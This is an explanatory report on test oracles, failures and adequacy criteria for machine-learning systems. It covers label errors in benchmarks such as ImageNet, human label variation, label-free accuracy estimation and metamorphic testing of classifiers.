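# Test oracles, failures and adequate tests for machine-learning systems

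## What are oracles, failures and adequate tests, and why are they hard to apply to learned programs?

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. This requires a *test oracle*, which is whatever the tester uses to tell acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. It might be a written specification, a second program or a knowledgeable colleague. Testers have to decide what counts as a failure, since programs do many imperfect things that nobody minds. They also need a rule for when to stop testing, called an *adequacy criterion*.

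People developed these ideas for programs written line by line for a stated purpose. Machine-learning *models* include image classifiers, speech recognisers and the language models behind chatbots. To make one, engineers collect examples, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a general-purpose function until the function reproduces the examples well. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished model follows, and for many tasks nobody could. Most models are part of a larger *system*, meaning the whole product with its other software, its data and its users.

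### Testing an ordinary program

Suppose a function computes income tax under a made-up law that charges 10 per cent on the first 10,000 of income and 20 per cent on everything above that. *Test Case Selection and Adequacy Criteria* (Pezzè and Young, 2007) defines a test case as a set of inputs and execution conditions together with a criterion for passing. One test case for this function is an income of 15,000 with an expected result of 2,000, made up of 1,000 from each rate. The oracle is the statute, which any clerk can apply by hand.

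An oracle is only as reliable as the basis for its verdicts. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review of 83 studies, Mughal and Bilal (2026) recommend asking what one would cite to defend a verdict. For the tax function, one would cite the law. A hurried tester might instead run the function once and use its output, 2,000, as the expected value in later tests. Such a test catches later changes to the function but misses any mistake that was already there when the output was recorded.

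Suppose the programmer typed 12,000 instead of 10,000 in the line that chooses between the two rates. The standard vocabulary for describing this mistake and its effects comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). The mistyped number is a *fault*, the cause of an error. The fault is dormant for an income of 8,000 or 15,000, because the function still returns the right tax. An income of 11,000 activates it, and the function applies the lower rate throughout and stores 1,100 instead of 1,200. That wrong internal value is an *error*, a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. If a later line subtracts a tax credit of 1,500 and sets negative results to zero, the taxpayer owes nothing either way, so no failure occurs. Without the credit, the taxpayer receives a bill for 1,100. This is a *failure*, an event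 in which the service delivered deviates from correct service.

Avižienis and colleagues add qualifications to this chain that are important for learned programs. A system can follow its specification and still fail if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. A component's failure is a fault for the system that contains it, and that system may or may not tolerate the fault. They also accept that systems do fail, and use the term *dependability failure* only when a system fails more often or more severely than is acceptable. Somebody therefore has to set the acceptable rate, and for learned models people dispute both the rate and which wrong outputs count toward it.

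This report uses the order fault, error, failure, but other sources use these terms differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows an international standard in which a fault is the manifestation of an error, which can be a human mistake, so error comes before fault. Khlaaf remarks that the terms have no consistent meaning across standards.

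### When to stop testing

Testing the tax function with incomes of 8,000 and 15,000 runs every line and takes both sides of its one decision. This test set therefore has 100 per cent *statement coverage* and 100 per cent *branch coverage*, but both tests pass despite the fault.

Coverage measures of this kind are adequacy criteria. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) defines a criterion as a function C of a program p, a specification s and a test set t. The value of C(p, s, t) is true or false when the criterion is used as a stopping rule, and a number from 0 to 1 when it is used as a measurement. A tester can turn a measurement into a stopping rule by setting a minimum. Another family of criteria uses *mutants*, which are copies of the program with a deliberate fault. The score is the share of mutants whose output differs from the original's on at least one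 test, leaving out mutants that behave exactly like the original. A tester who planted the 12,000 in a correct tax function would see that the two tests miss it, and would know to add a test with an income between theirs.

In the 1970s John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart wanted a criterion for test sets that would ensure a program had no errors if it passed. All test sets satisfying the criterion had to agree in their results, and for every error in the program, at least one such set had to be able to reveal it. Howden pointed out in 1976 that no computable criterion meets both requirements. Pezzè and Young therefore compare adequacy criteria to building codes. Nobody buys a house just because it is up to code, but people do refuse houses that are not. Similarly, a test set that never runs some line of a program is inadequate to guard against faults in that line, but running every line is only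 some evidence that the set is thorough.

Testers can compute a coverage score without an oracle. As Zhu and colleagues observe, testers must still check the outputs against the specification, but the score is the same whether the outputs are right or wrong. This makes coverage attractive where oracles are scarce, but also easy to over-interpret.

### Training and scoring a digit reader

A bank wants software that reads the amounts on handwritten cheques. Its main component is a model that takes a 28-by-28-pixel picture of one digit and returns a score for each digit from 0 to 9. The digit with the highest score is the reading. The pictures are the same size as those in MNIST, a public collection of 70,000 labelled digits that researchers have used to try out many testing methods for neural networks.

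To train the model, engineers collect pictures and have people write down which digit each one shows, called its *label*. The label is meant to record the *ground truth*, the correct answer, but it can be wrong. A training program runs the model on a batch of pictures, computes how far the scores are from the labels, and slightly adjusts each of the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the difference. It repeats this until the difference stops shrinking.

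A model with enough weights can memorise the pictures it was trained on, so that it is perfect on those and useless on others. Kästner (2025) explains in *Machine Learning in Production* that this problem, called overfitting, is why engineers score models on data they held back from training. They usually hold back two portions. They use the first, the validation data, to choose settings such as the size of the model. Those choices tune the model to the validation pictures, so engineers ideally use the second portion, the test data, only once, for the final score. If the model's reading matches the label on 9,900 of 10,000 test pictures, its accuracy is 99 per cent.

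Kästner describes such a figure as a measure of fit rather than correctness. It also applies only to pictures that resemble the test data, so it may not hold for cheques from a new scanner or from a country where people put a bar through their sevens.

Machine-learning researchers generally mean this scoring when they talk about testing a model. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022) point out in *Software Testing for Machine Learning* that software testers use the word more broadly, to mean checking how a whole system behaves, including its robustness, reliability and efficiency. The bank's system contains a scanner, a routine that cuts the amount box into single digits, the model, and a rule that sends doubtful cheques to a clerk. If the model misreads a 1 as a 7 and the clerk corrects it, a component has failed but the system has not. If the cutting routine drops the last digit, the customer gets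 the wrong sum even if the model makes no mistakes.

The training program needs its own tests, and it is hard to test. Marijan and Gotlieb note that the fault behind a bad model may lie in the data as well as in the code. Suppose a bug in the training program pairs one picture in fifty with its neighbour's label. The program still runs to the end and produces a reader that scores, say, 98.5 per cent. Without the bug, the reader might have scored 99, but nobody can tell that from the 98.5, because no document specifies the correct score, let alone the correct weights.

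### Programs without an oracle

Elaine Weyuker described this problem in 1982, long before learned models were common. Her paper, *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, disputes what she calls the oracle assumption, the belief that a tester can routinely tell whether an output is correct. She calls a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if one exists in principle but would take extraordinary effort to apply.

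She sorts such programs into three classes:

- programs that people write in order to find an answer, and would not have needed to write had they known it
- programs that produce so much output that nobody can check it all
- programs whose tester has misunderstood the task, and so compares the output with the wrong specification.

In the case of the misunderstanding an oracle seems to be present, and its verdicts are false.

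Weyuker observes that people can often recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. An accountant who doesn't know the value of a large corporation's assets can still reject a balance sheet that puts them at $300. This ability is a *partial oracle*, and it can be quite precise. Her other example is the sine of 42°. Sine increases from 0° to 90°, so the answer must lie between sin 30°, which is 0.5, and sin 45°, which is about 0.707. The curve also bends downwards between those points, so it stays above the straight line joining them, which raises the lower bound to about 0.666. These bounds show that a program returning 0.75 is certainly wrong, but they don't detect the error if it returns 0.68, when the true value is about 0.669.

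Testers can also fall back on a *pseudo-oracle*, a second program written independently to the same specification and run on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong, but the comparison does not show which. If they agree, the tester can be more confident only to the extent that the programs are independent. Marijan and Gotlieb warn that separately written programs can contain the same errors. The risk seems greater for learned models, since two digit readers trained on the same mislabelled pictures can learn the same mistakes.

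Weyuker also discusses the common habit of running a program on simple inputs with known answers and extrapolating to the rest. Testing on a labelled set is similar, because the engineer extrapolates from inputs whose answers somebody has already supplied to the cheques that will arrive next year.

### Where learned models belong

People write some programs because they do not know the answer, and a learned model is one of these. Kästner explains why by comparing two function descriptions. The first is for a function that computes tax deductions, and it cites the section of the US tax code that defines the calculation. A developer can write and test the function from that description alone. The second reads "Return the text spoken within the audio file." Everyone understands the purpose, but the description does not specify the correct output for a given recording or how many mistakes a transcript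 may contain. Kästner thinks engineers use machine learning because they do not know how to specify such functions. Breck, Cai and colleagues, drawing on experience with production systems at Google, also say that it is difficult to write specific tests for a model whose predictions are hard to specify beforehand.

Anyone can read most pictures of digits, which makes the digit reader an easier case than a model that forecasts which patients will fall ill. But nobody can supply the general rule that turns 784 grey values into a digit, and a tester would need that rule to check new pictures without looking at them. Without it, a person has to look at each picture, and a bank with millions of cheques has too much output to check this way. A person who has never seen a barred seven may also judge the picture by the wrong standard, which is again the tester's misconception. The digit reader therefore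 belongs partly to each of Weyuker's classes, though the missing rule is the underlying problem.

Kästner concedes that ordinary software rarely has a complete formal specification either, and that engineers routinely work from vague ones. Learned programs differ in degree, but the difference is large. People can settle a dispute about what a tax function should return by reading the statute, but no comparable document defines the correct reading of a handwritten character.

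A program is non-testable more because of its task than because it was learned. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) tests language models that answer questions about a decision problem with a full mathematical description. A model checker, a program that computes exact properties of such problems, supplies the right answer to every question. These language models are as opaque as any others, but they have a full oracle within this task.

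### The formal definitions

The most widely used definitions come from *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), which traces the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by Howden. It describes testing as a sequence of stimuli and observed responses. A stimulus can be an input, a configuration setting or the contents of a database, and a response can be an output, a running time or the heat a machine gives off. For a program that squares its input i, a sequence is acceptable if the output o satisfies o = i².

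A test oracle D is then a partial function from test activity sequences to true or false. True means that the behaviour is acceptable. "Partial" means that D may give no verdict at all on some sequences. To say how good an oracle is, Barr and colleagues compare it with the ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that covers every sequence and always gives the right answer. They add that nobody can know G except in the most trivial cases. For a sequence a, the two standards are:

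- D is *sound* if D(a) ⇒ G(a): whatever the oracle accepts is in fact acceptable.
- D is *complete* if G(a) ⇒ D(a): whatever is in fact acceptable, the oracle accepts.

An oracle is unsound if it accepts an unacceptable output (a *miss*) and incomplete if it rejects an acceptable one (a *false alarm*). The window around sin 42° never rejects the true value, so it is complete for that input, but it is unsound because 0.68 also passes. An oracle that accepted only 0.6691 would let no badly wrong value through, but it would be incomplete because it would reject 0.66913, which is also a good answer. Barr and colleagues say that, in general, no oracle can be both sound and complete. They allow one philosophical exception, which is that if correctness is whatever a human judge says it is, the human oracle is correct by definition. That position would be odd for tax, but it is less odd for the quality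 of a summary.

Some oracles can offer only a degree of belief. A *probabilistic* oracle D̃ returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict. Barr and colleagues call it probabilistically sound if

P(D̃(w) = 1) > ½ + ε ⇒ G(w)

and probabilistically complete if the implication runs the other way, where w is a test sequence and ε is a margin too large to neglect. The margin is there so that repetition can help. If an oracle accepts a given sequence with probability 0.6, the majority of 101 independent verdicts will come out as "accept" about 98 times in 100. But independence is doing the work. Asking the same person about the same smudged digit 101 times mostly reveals that person's habit.

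Barr and colleagues also classified 694 publications on oracles from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 dealt with oracles specified in a formal language and 245 with oracles derived from something else, such as an earlier version of the program. Another 76 concerned implicit oracles, which detect only obvious trouble such as a crash, and 56 dealt with the lack of an automatic oracle. Nearly half of that work assumes a formal specification, which the digit reader lacks, and a crash detector shows only that the software returned some digit. The remaining options are derived oracles, including *metamorphic relations* (rules for how an output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a stated way), and people judging the output.

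In machine learning, people's judgements mostly take the form of data. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) states that the oracle is the data, and that the data do not always represent the problem correctly. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), a study of a benchmark for language-model agents, attributes the trouble more to neglect of the oracle than to the lack of one. Every test run uses the oracle without checking it, so the oracle's own faults go unnoticed. The study proposes planting faults in the oracle, as mutation testing does in programs, to see whether they are detected.

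### What the digit reader leaves open

Some people may read a picture of a handwritten digit as a 4 and others as a 9. If the picture is labelled 9, the customer may have meant a 9, or a tired labeller may have made a mistake. The pen stroke may also be ambiguous, in which case the ground truth G has no obvious value to return. It is therefore unclear what justifies marking a model's answer of 4 as wrong.

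Suppose that question has an answer and the model reads 99 digits in 100 correctly. If its errors are independent, it reads a six-digit amount entirely correctly about 94 times in 100. The bank knew when it bought the software that some readings would be wrong, which is why it hired the clerk. Some misreadings cost a customer a penny and others cost thousands. Which misreadings count as failures, and how many can there be before the system as a whole has failed?

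The bank must also decide how much testing is enough. Statement coverage doesn't help, because the software performs the same multiplications and additions for every picture, so a single test can run almost every line. Testing every possible picture is impossible because, with 256 shades of grey per pixel, there are about 10^1,888 of them, nearly all noise that no customer will ever write. Ten thousand labelled digits are a tiny fraction of those pictures, though they may be a large sample of what appears on real cheques. The bank still needs a way to measure whether it has the right ten thousand and whether it needs more.

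## Can human labels serve as the oracle?

A labelled test set is an oracle only for the inputs it contains. A wrong label can cause both kinds of oracle error. Comparing that label with the model's output raises a false alarm if the model is right, and misses the error if the model gives the same wrong answer.

### What can be wrong with a label

Some labels are wrong even though a right answer exists, because the annotator pressed 7 for a 1 or didn't know the subject well enough. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers, contains a picture labelled "Saharan horned viper". Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and relabelled the snake as a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost the same.

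Other inputs have no single right answer. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* gives the example of a bucket of oranges, for which "bucket" and "oranges" are both reasonable. ImageNet allows one label per picture, and according to Volkov and colleagues, that label typically came from the search query used to find the picture. A digit that might be a 4 or a 9 is instead ambiguous because the picture holds too little information to tell which it is.

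Raters can also disagree about an item they can read clearly. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) quotes an exchange in which one person asks whether everything is okay and the other answers, "I'm just mad at my agent." Careful readers may disagree about whether that means yes or no, just as they may disagree about whether a comment is toxic. Plank cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found plausible variation in at least 20 per cent of their data.

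### How many labels are wrong

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) is an early broad count of wrong labels, covering ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. For each set, a model scored items it had not trained on, and an algorithm flagged those where another class scored well above the label. Five crowdworkers then checked each flagged item, or a sample of them in the two largest sets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five saw what it named. The workers confirmed about half of the flags. The error rate averaged at least 3.3 per cent across the sets and ranged from 0.15 per cent for MNIST's digits to 10.1 per cent for a set of quick sketches.

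ImageNet had 2,916 wrong labels by this count, or 5.8 per cent. Most of the workers agreed on a different label for only 1,428 of them. In the other cases they saw both candidate objects, saw neither, or reached no majority. Experts who spent longer on a sample found problems in 16 per cent of the pictures that the algorithm had not flagged, so Northcutt and colleagues thought the full error rate was closer to 20 per cent.

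More recently, Volkov and colleagues had seven trained annotators check all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set. They found that about 12 per cent of the labels were wrong, 33.3 per cent of the pictures showed objects from several classes and 3.8 per cent showed nothing from any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared these annotations with an earlier relabelling of the same pictures. Guo found that 11.1 per cent of the original labels are wrong according to the new annotations and 15.7 per cent according to the earlier ones, and that the two agree on whether a label is right for only 86 per cent of pictures. The measured error rate therefore depends a good deal on who checks the labels.

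*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports an audit of 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco lawsuits, each labelled as one of 16 document types. Seven students spent about two years on the audit. They judged 10.5 per cent of the labels wrong, because the page fit no category (5.2 per cent), belonged in a different one (3.8 per cent) or fit more than one (1.5 per cent). The error rate was 31 per cent among pages labelled as letters. About half of those wrongly labelled pages fit no category, and most of the rest are memos. The original release did not define its categories, so the audit counted a label as wrong when it departed from criteria that the auditors wrote afterwards.

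In tasks that need more complex labels, the most common labelling error can be an omission. Object detectors draw boxes around things in a picture, and *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports 1,835 missing boxes in the training set of one standard dataset, compared with 29 boxes with the wrong class. A detector that finds one of the missing objects gets no credit for it and may be penalised.

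Test sets for language models have the same problem, as do the hidden tests in coding benchmarks. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set meant to be hard for the best models. They accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. The eight models they tested scored on average 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised set. The reviewers had consulted models' answers while checking the answer key, so part of the increase may come from bias in the revised key towards those answers.

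### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a test set has 10,000 items with two possible answers, and 3 per cent of its labels are wrong. A model is truly right on 98 per cent of the items, and its errors are independent of the labels' errors. The items then divide as follows:

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 9,506 passes | 294 false alarms |
| Model wrong | 194 real failures reported | 6 real failures missed |

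The measured accuracy is (9,506 + 6) / 10,000, or 95.12 per cent. The engineer sees 488 failures, of which 294 are caused by wrong labels and 194 by the model, and 6 real errors stay hidden. A label error rate of 3 per cent therefore makes 60 per cent of the reported failures false alarms. This share rises as the model improves. If the model were right on 99.5 per cent of items, about 86 per cent of its reported failures would be false alarms. With more than two classes, fewer errors stay hidden, because the model and the label have to give the same wrong answer.

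If the errors really are independent and somebody knows the labels' error rate n, the true accuracy a follows from the measured accuracy m:

a = (m − n) / (1 − 2n) = (0.9512 − 0.03) / 0.94 = 0.98

This corrects the score without showing which failures are real. It also makes the estimate less precise. In this example, about 2.7 items with noisy labels give as precise an estimate of accuracy as one item with a perfect label. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, calculated ratios of this kind and thought them surprisingly low for realistic error rates.

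Wrong labels are concentrated among the items that models fail on, and this matters most when people build hard tests from those items. Guo found wrong labels on 28 per cent of the ImageNet pictures that one older classifier failed on, and on 61 per cent of those that 66 classifiers trained with ImageNet's labels all failed on. The builder of a hard test wants correctly labelled pictures of a single object for which no classifier named anything actually present, but only 11 per cent of the pictures that all 66 failed on were of this kind.

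The remaining failures on an old test can be real model errors as well as label noise. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples of fifteen test sets that many people regarded as solved. Label noise accounted for more than half of the models' failures on most of them. But on most of the cleaned sets, no model available in January 2025 got everything right, and some of the remaining errors were on grade-school arithmetic.

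### When the model and the labels make the same mistakes

The independence assumption is often false. With the same 300 wrong labels and 200 model errors, the number of reported failures is 500 − 2k, where k is the number of items on which both the label and the model are wrong. If k is 0, the measured accuracy is 95 per cent. If k is 200, it is 99 per cent, one point above the true accuracy. In that case, all 100 reported failures are false alarms and none of the 200 real errors is reported.

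An engineer who knows only the measured accuracy of 95.12 per cent and the 3 per cent label error rate can therefore conclude only that the true accuracy lies between 92.12 and 98.12 per cent. Lam and Stork also derived bounds for labellers and classifiers that are not independent.

The best-scoring model on RVL-CDIP seems to reproduce most of the dataset's wrong labels. Its reported accuracy is 98.8 per cent. Leaving aside the pages that fit several categories, about 9 per cent of the labels are wrong, so if the test portion is typical, a model with that score must reproduce the wrong label on at least 7.8 per cent of pages. Larson and Leach explain that the errors follow consistent patterns, such as memos filed as letters, so a model can learn them from the training pages as it learns anything else.

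When labelling mistakes are random, however, a model can become more reliable than its oracle. Cormack and Kołcz (2009) found in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that labels from users' feedback had higher error rates than the best spam filters, including filters trained on labels from the same source.

ImageNet shows signs of shared mistakes too. Volkov and colleagues changed the labels of 2,763 pictures that show a single class. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, gives the new label for 36 per cent of them, while the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 does so for 46 per cent. Across all single-class pictures, EVA-02 leads by 92 per cent to 78. Annotators saw suggestions from language models during the final check, which may explain part of the reversal.

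Northcutt and colleagues had found something similar. On the ImageNet pictures with a clear correction, the classifier that ranked first of 34 by the old labels fell to 29th by the corrected ones, and the one that had ranked last came first. The rankings hardly changed over the whole test set. The reversal may also be partly due to selection, since they used a mid-sized classifier to find the errors and counted a picture as correctable only when the workers agreed with that classifier's prediction.

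Agreement with known wrong labels can be a warning sign. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) ran 114 models on seven benchmarks. One reward model, a model that scores other models' answers, agreed with the detected wrong labels 78 per cent of the time, against 38 per cent for its peers. They suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmark or that its makers tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but they cannot tell which.

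### Relabelling, voting and keeping every answer

The obvious remedy is to correct the labels. Checking only the reported failures takes little work but can mislead badly. In the case above where k is 200, the engineer would find 100 wrong labels, correct them all and report a perfect score for a model with 200 errors.

Comparing many models' answers can help find faulty questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) flags questions on which models with high overall scores do no better than weak ones. Experts found faults in up to 84 per cent of the flagged questions. Such faults can change rankings considerably. On one arithmetic test, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after other researchers removed the faulty questions.

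Land and Bikel fit two curves to each question. As models get stronger, the probability of matching the answer key approaches one on the first curve and zero on the second. If the falling curve fits better, the key's answer is suspect. Of their 200 most suspect questions, 95 per cent were mislabelled by a standard that came from other language models.

These methods give few false alarms near the top of their lists, but they miss many flawed items. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), automatic signals caught between 2 and 4 of the 9 flawed questions that experts had identified among 373. Nine is a very small sample, but more generally, these methods can't flag a faulty question if every model gives the faulty answer. On RVL-CDIP, Larson and Leach found that a model trained on the labels assigned high confidence to the wrong ones, and concluded that only people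 could establish the error rate.

However, people need more than one pass to label data reliably. Volkov and colleagues expected clear guidelines and trained annotators to be enough, but they had to revise the guidelines repeatedly as odd cases turned up. When annotators reconsidered difficult pictures on which GPT-4o disagreed with them, they accepted the model's suggestion about half the time.

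Another remedy is to ask several people and take the majority answer. If five raters each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong on a yes-or-no question, the majority is wrong 0.9 per cent of the time. Voting does not correct a mistake that most raters share, such as mistaking a sidewinder for a viper from the Sahara.

It also gives unstable results on ambiguous inputs. Suppose 60 per cent of all readers would call a certain digit a 9 and the others would call it a 4. The majority of a panel of five will choose 9 about 68 per cent of the time, so a different panel could easily change whether the model passes.

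The remaining option is to keep the whole distribution of answers as the reference. CIFAR-10H does this for 10,000 small photographs, with about 50 votes for each. A tester can then compare the votes p with the model's scores q, for example by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), which is zero when they match. For the digit above, three models might compare like this:

| Model's scores for 9 and 4 | Verdict by majority label | Divergence from the 60/40 vote |
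|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | pass | 1.18 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | pass | 0 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | fail | 0.05 |

Testing against the majority label passes a model that is almost certain of a reading many people doubt, and fails one whose probabilities nearly match the split in people's votes. Testing against the distribution of votes reverses both results, but it needs many more votes per item. Even with fifty votes, the 60 per cent figure has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The tester must also decide how far a model's probabilities may diverge from the distribution.

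### Noise or information?

These remedies rest on different ideas of what it means when labels disagree. *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* takes the traditional view that if two labels for the same input conflict, at least one must be incorrect. On this view, each label is a noisy reading of a single truth, and more or better labellers bring the tester closer to it. A pass means that the model gave the answer an ideal labeller would give, or at least the best available estimate of it.

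Plank objects that this assumes what it needs to show. Where several answers are plausible, a single label discards information about the input and about the people who read it, and a model trained and scored on such labels can score higher without getting better at the task. Plank uses the term "human label variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the labels cannot all be right. On this view, a pass might mean that the model gave an answer that a reasonable share of people give, or that its scores are distributed across the possible answers in the same way as people's answers. A chatbot that always gives the minority's reading of an ambiguous remark could meet the first standard and fail the second.

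Plank accepts that questions such as the capital of Italy have a single true answer, so the dispute is mostly about which other questions have one. That seems to depend on whether the right answer exists independently of the raters. The customer who wrote the cheque meant either a 4 or a 9, so there is one truth even if fifty readers disagree. Their disagreement shows that the picture is unclear, which is a good reason to send it to the clerk. Whether a comment is toxic may depend only on how people take it, and then the result depends on which people the tester asks.

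Plank acknowledges that the information view has a practical weakness, because the distribution of labels includes careless mistakes as well as considered judgements. If 2 of 50 voters label a clear 1 as a 7, the count does not show whether they made a mistake or meant it. As of 2022, theory on how errors differ from hard cases was still lacking.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed treating labelling as a measurement that varies with, among other things, the difficulty of the item, the labeller's bias and passing circumstances. Its framework allows the truth to be shared by all labellers or to differ between individuals, and includes a diagnostic for which assumption fits a given task better. This seems more useful than choosing one view for all tasks, as the title of the position paper *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not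 an Objective Truth* (2026) does.

### Predicting the outcome without labels

Labels are expensive, and inputs that arrive after release have none, so some researchers try to predict whether an output is correct. *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem* (Guerriero, 2020) builds an "oracle surrogate" for a small digit classifier from three kinds of rule. People wrote some rules by hand, an algorithm extracted others from the training images, and a second model, trained on 2,500 labelled examples, learned which patterns in the classifier's scores tend to accompany errors.

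Over five runs of 20,000 pictures, the reader was right about 96.1 per cent of the time, and the surrogate estimated its accuracy at 92.3 per cent. Guerriero also tried taking the majority answer of three networks as correct, which gave an estimate of 98.6 per cent. An underestimate is the safer error, as Guerriero argues. But the totals imply that in an average run the surrogate reported about 1,540 failures when there were fewer than 800, so about half or more were false alarms. The majority method missed at least 500 of some 800 real failures. The handwritten rules also relied on knowing whether each digit was below 5, which a tester with unlabelled cheques would not know.

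Agreement between models can supply a majority answer, and it can also be used to estimate each model's accuracy without any labels. Suppose three models answer two-class questions, with independent errors that are equally likely in both classes. If models i and j agree on a share c of the items, then 2c − 1 = (2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1), where aᵢ and aⱼ are their accuracies. The three pairs of models give three equations, which can be solved for the three accuracies if all the models do better than chance. For example, agreement rates of 93.2, 88.4 and 86.0 per cent correspond to accuracies of 98, 95 and 90 per cent.

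The method depends on the models' errors being independent. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) proposes a check that uses a fourth model. Four models form four trios, and if the trios give inconsistent accuracies for the same model, the errors are correlated. The check cannot detect every correlation. If all four models make identical mistakes, they agree on every item, and every trio gives an estimated accuracy of 100 per cent.

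## How can a test find errors when the right answer is unknown?

A tester who doesn't know the right answer for any input can still check whether outputs are consistent with each other. *Metamorphic testing* compares one program's outputs for related inputs, and *differential testing* compares several programs' outputs for the same input. Both can expose errors, but they miss any that leave the outputs consistent.

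### From one input to a related one

Weyuker's bounds for the sine of 42° rule out 0.75 but allow 0.68, which is also wrong. A tester who knows that sin x = sin(180° − x) can also run the program on 138°. If the program returns 0.68 for 42° and 0.669 for 138°, at least one of the outputs is wrong.

Every metamorphic test follows these steps. The tester takes a *source input* (42°), transforms it into a *follow-up input* (138°), runs the program on both, and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. If they are not, the program has violated the metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a relation as an implication:

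Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here f is the program, Rᵢ is the relation between the inputs and Rₒ is the relation that must then hold between the outputs. For the sine program, Rᵢ is x₂ = 180° − x₁ and Rₒ is equality. Other relations require the output to change in a known way. For example, doubling every number in a list must double its standard deviation.

Some relations test a program better than others. A sine routine may first convert 138° to 42°, and a fault in the later steps would then produce the same wrong answer, 0.68, for both angles. Xie, Ho and colleagues (2010), in *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*, therefore prefer relations that make the program work differently on the two inputs. In their example, a program finds the shortest path between two points, and swapping the start and the end should not change the path's length. The swap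 is a good test of a program that searches forward from the start, because the program has to explore different paths, but it is a weaker test of one that searches from both ends at once.

Learned models have relations of the same kind:

| Under test | Change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour classifier | Reorder the training examples | Same prediction |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier | Rename the classes in the training data | Prediction renamed in the same way |
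| Digit reader | Brighten the picture slightly | Same digit |
| Steering model | Mirror the picture of the road | Same angle in the opposite direction |
| Language model judging whether a statement follows from a text | Paraphrase the text | Same verdict |
| Language model judging whether a review is positive | Negate the review | Different verdict |

Changing the training data tests the program that does the training. Changing a picture or a text tests the finished model.

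### Relations for the training program

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its labelled training examples. To classify a new picture, it finds the k most similar examples and returns their most common label. Storing the examples in a different order should not change the result.

This is enough to catch the bug that pairs every fiftieth training picture with its neighbour's label, which did not show up in the accuracy score. Suppose the digit reader is a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1. The tester records its readings, shuffles the training pictures, retrains the classifier and compares the new readings with the old ones. The bug now mislabels a mostly different set of pictures. If the ten digits are equally common, about 3.6 per cent of the readings change when none should.

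The relation is less useful for a neural network. The network trains on the pictures in batches, so their order affects the final weights, and a few readings may change even if the code is correct. The tester could require only that accuracy stay about the same, but this bug would pass that test.

Xie and colleagues handle this kind of problem by distinguishing two types of relation. A *necessary* relation holds for every correct implementation of the algorithm, so a violation proves a defect. The other type only reflects what users expect, and a correct program can violate it.

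The class-renaming relation is expected but not necessary for a nearest-neighbour classifier, because votes can tie. Suppose k is 3 and the nearest pictures are a 4, a 7 and a 9. A program that breaks ties by taking the first label on its list may choose a different picture's label after the renaming. When k is 1, ties in the vote are impossible, so the relation is necessary.

Removing a class can also change a correct prediction. Suppose k is 7 and the nearest pictures are three 4s, two 9s and two 7s, so the prediction is 4. The tester then deletes every 7 from the training data. If the next two nearest pictures are 9s, 9 now wins by four votes to three. Xie and colleagues show that this cannot happen when the winning label has more than half of the votes.

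They applied eleven relations to two classifiers in Weka, a widely used open-source package of learning algorithms. The nearest-neighbour classifier violated four of the expected relations and none of the necessary ones. The other classifier, naive Bayes, estimates each class's probability from an example's attributes, treating the attributes as independent. It violated several necessary relations. One cause was rounding. Another was that Weka added one to every class's count when estimating how common the class was. With eight training examples and six classes, a class with no examples got a probability of 1/14, and the classifier sometimes predicted labels that did not occur in the training data.

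These may not all be defects. Adding one to each count is a common, deliberate technique. Xie and colleagues also call the same tie-breaking rule a defect in naive Bayes but accept it in the nearest-neighbour classifier. A relation is necessary only relative to some description of the algorithm, and a developer may have had a different one in mind.

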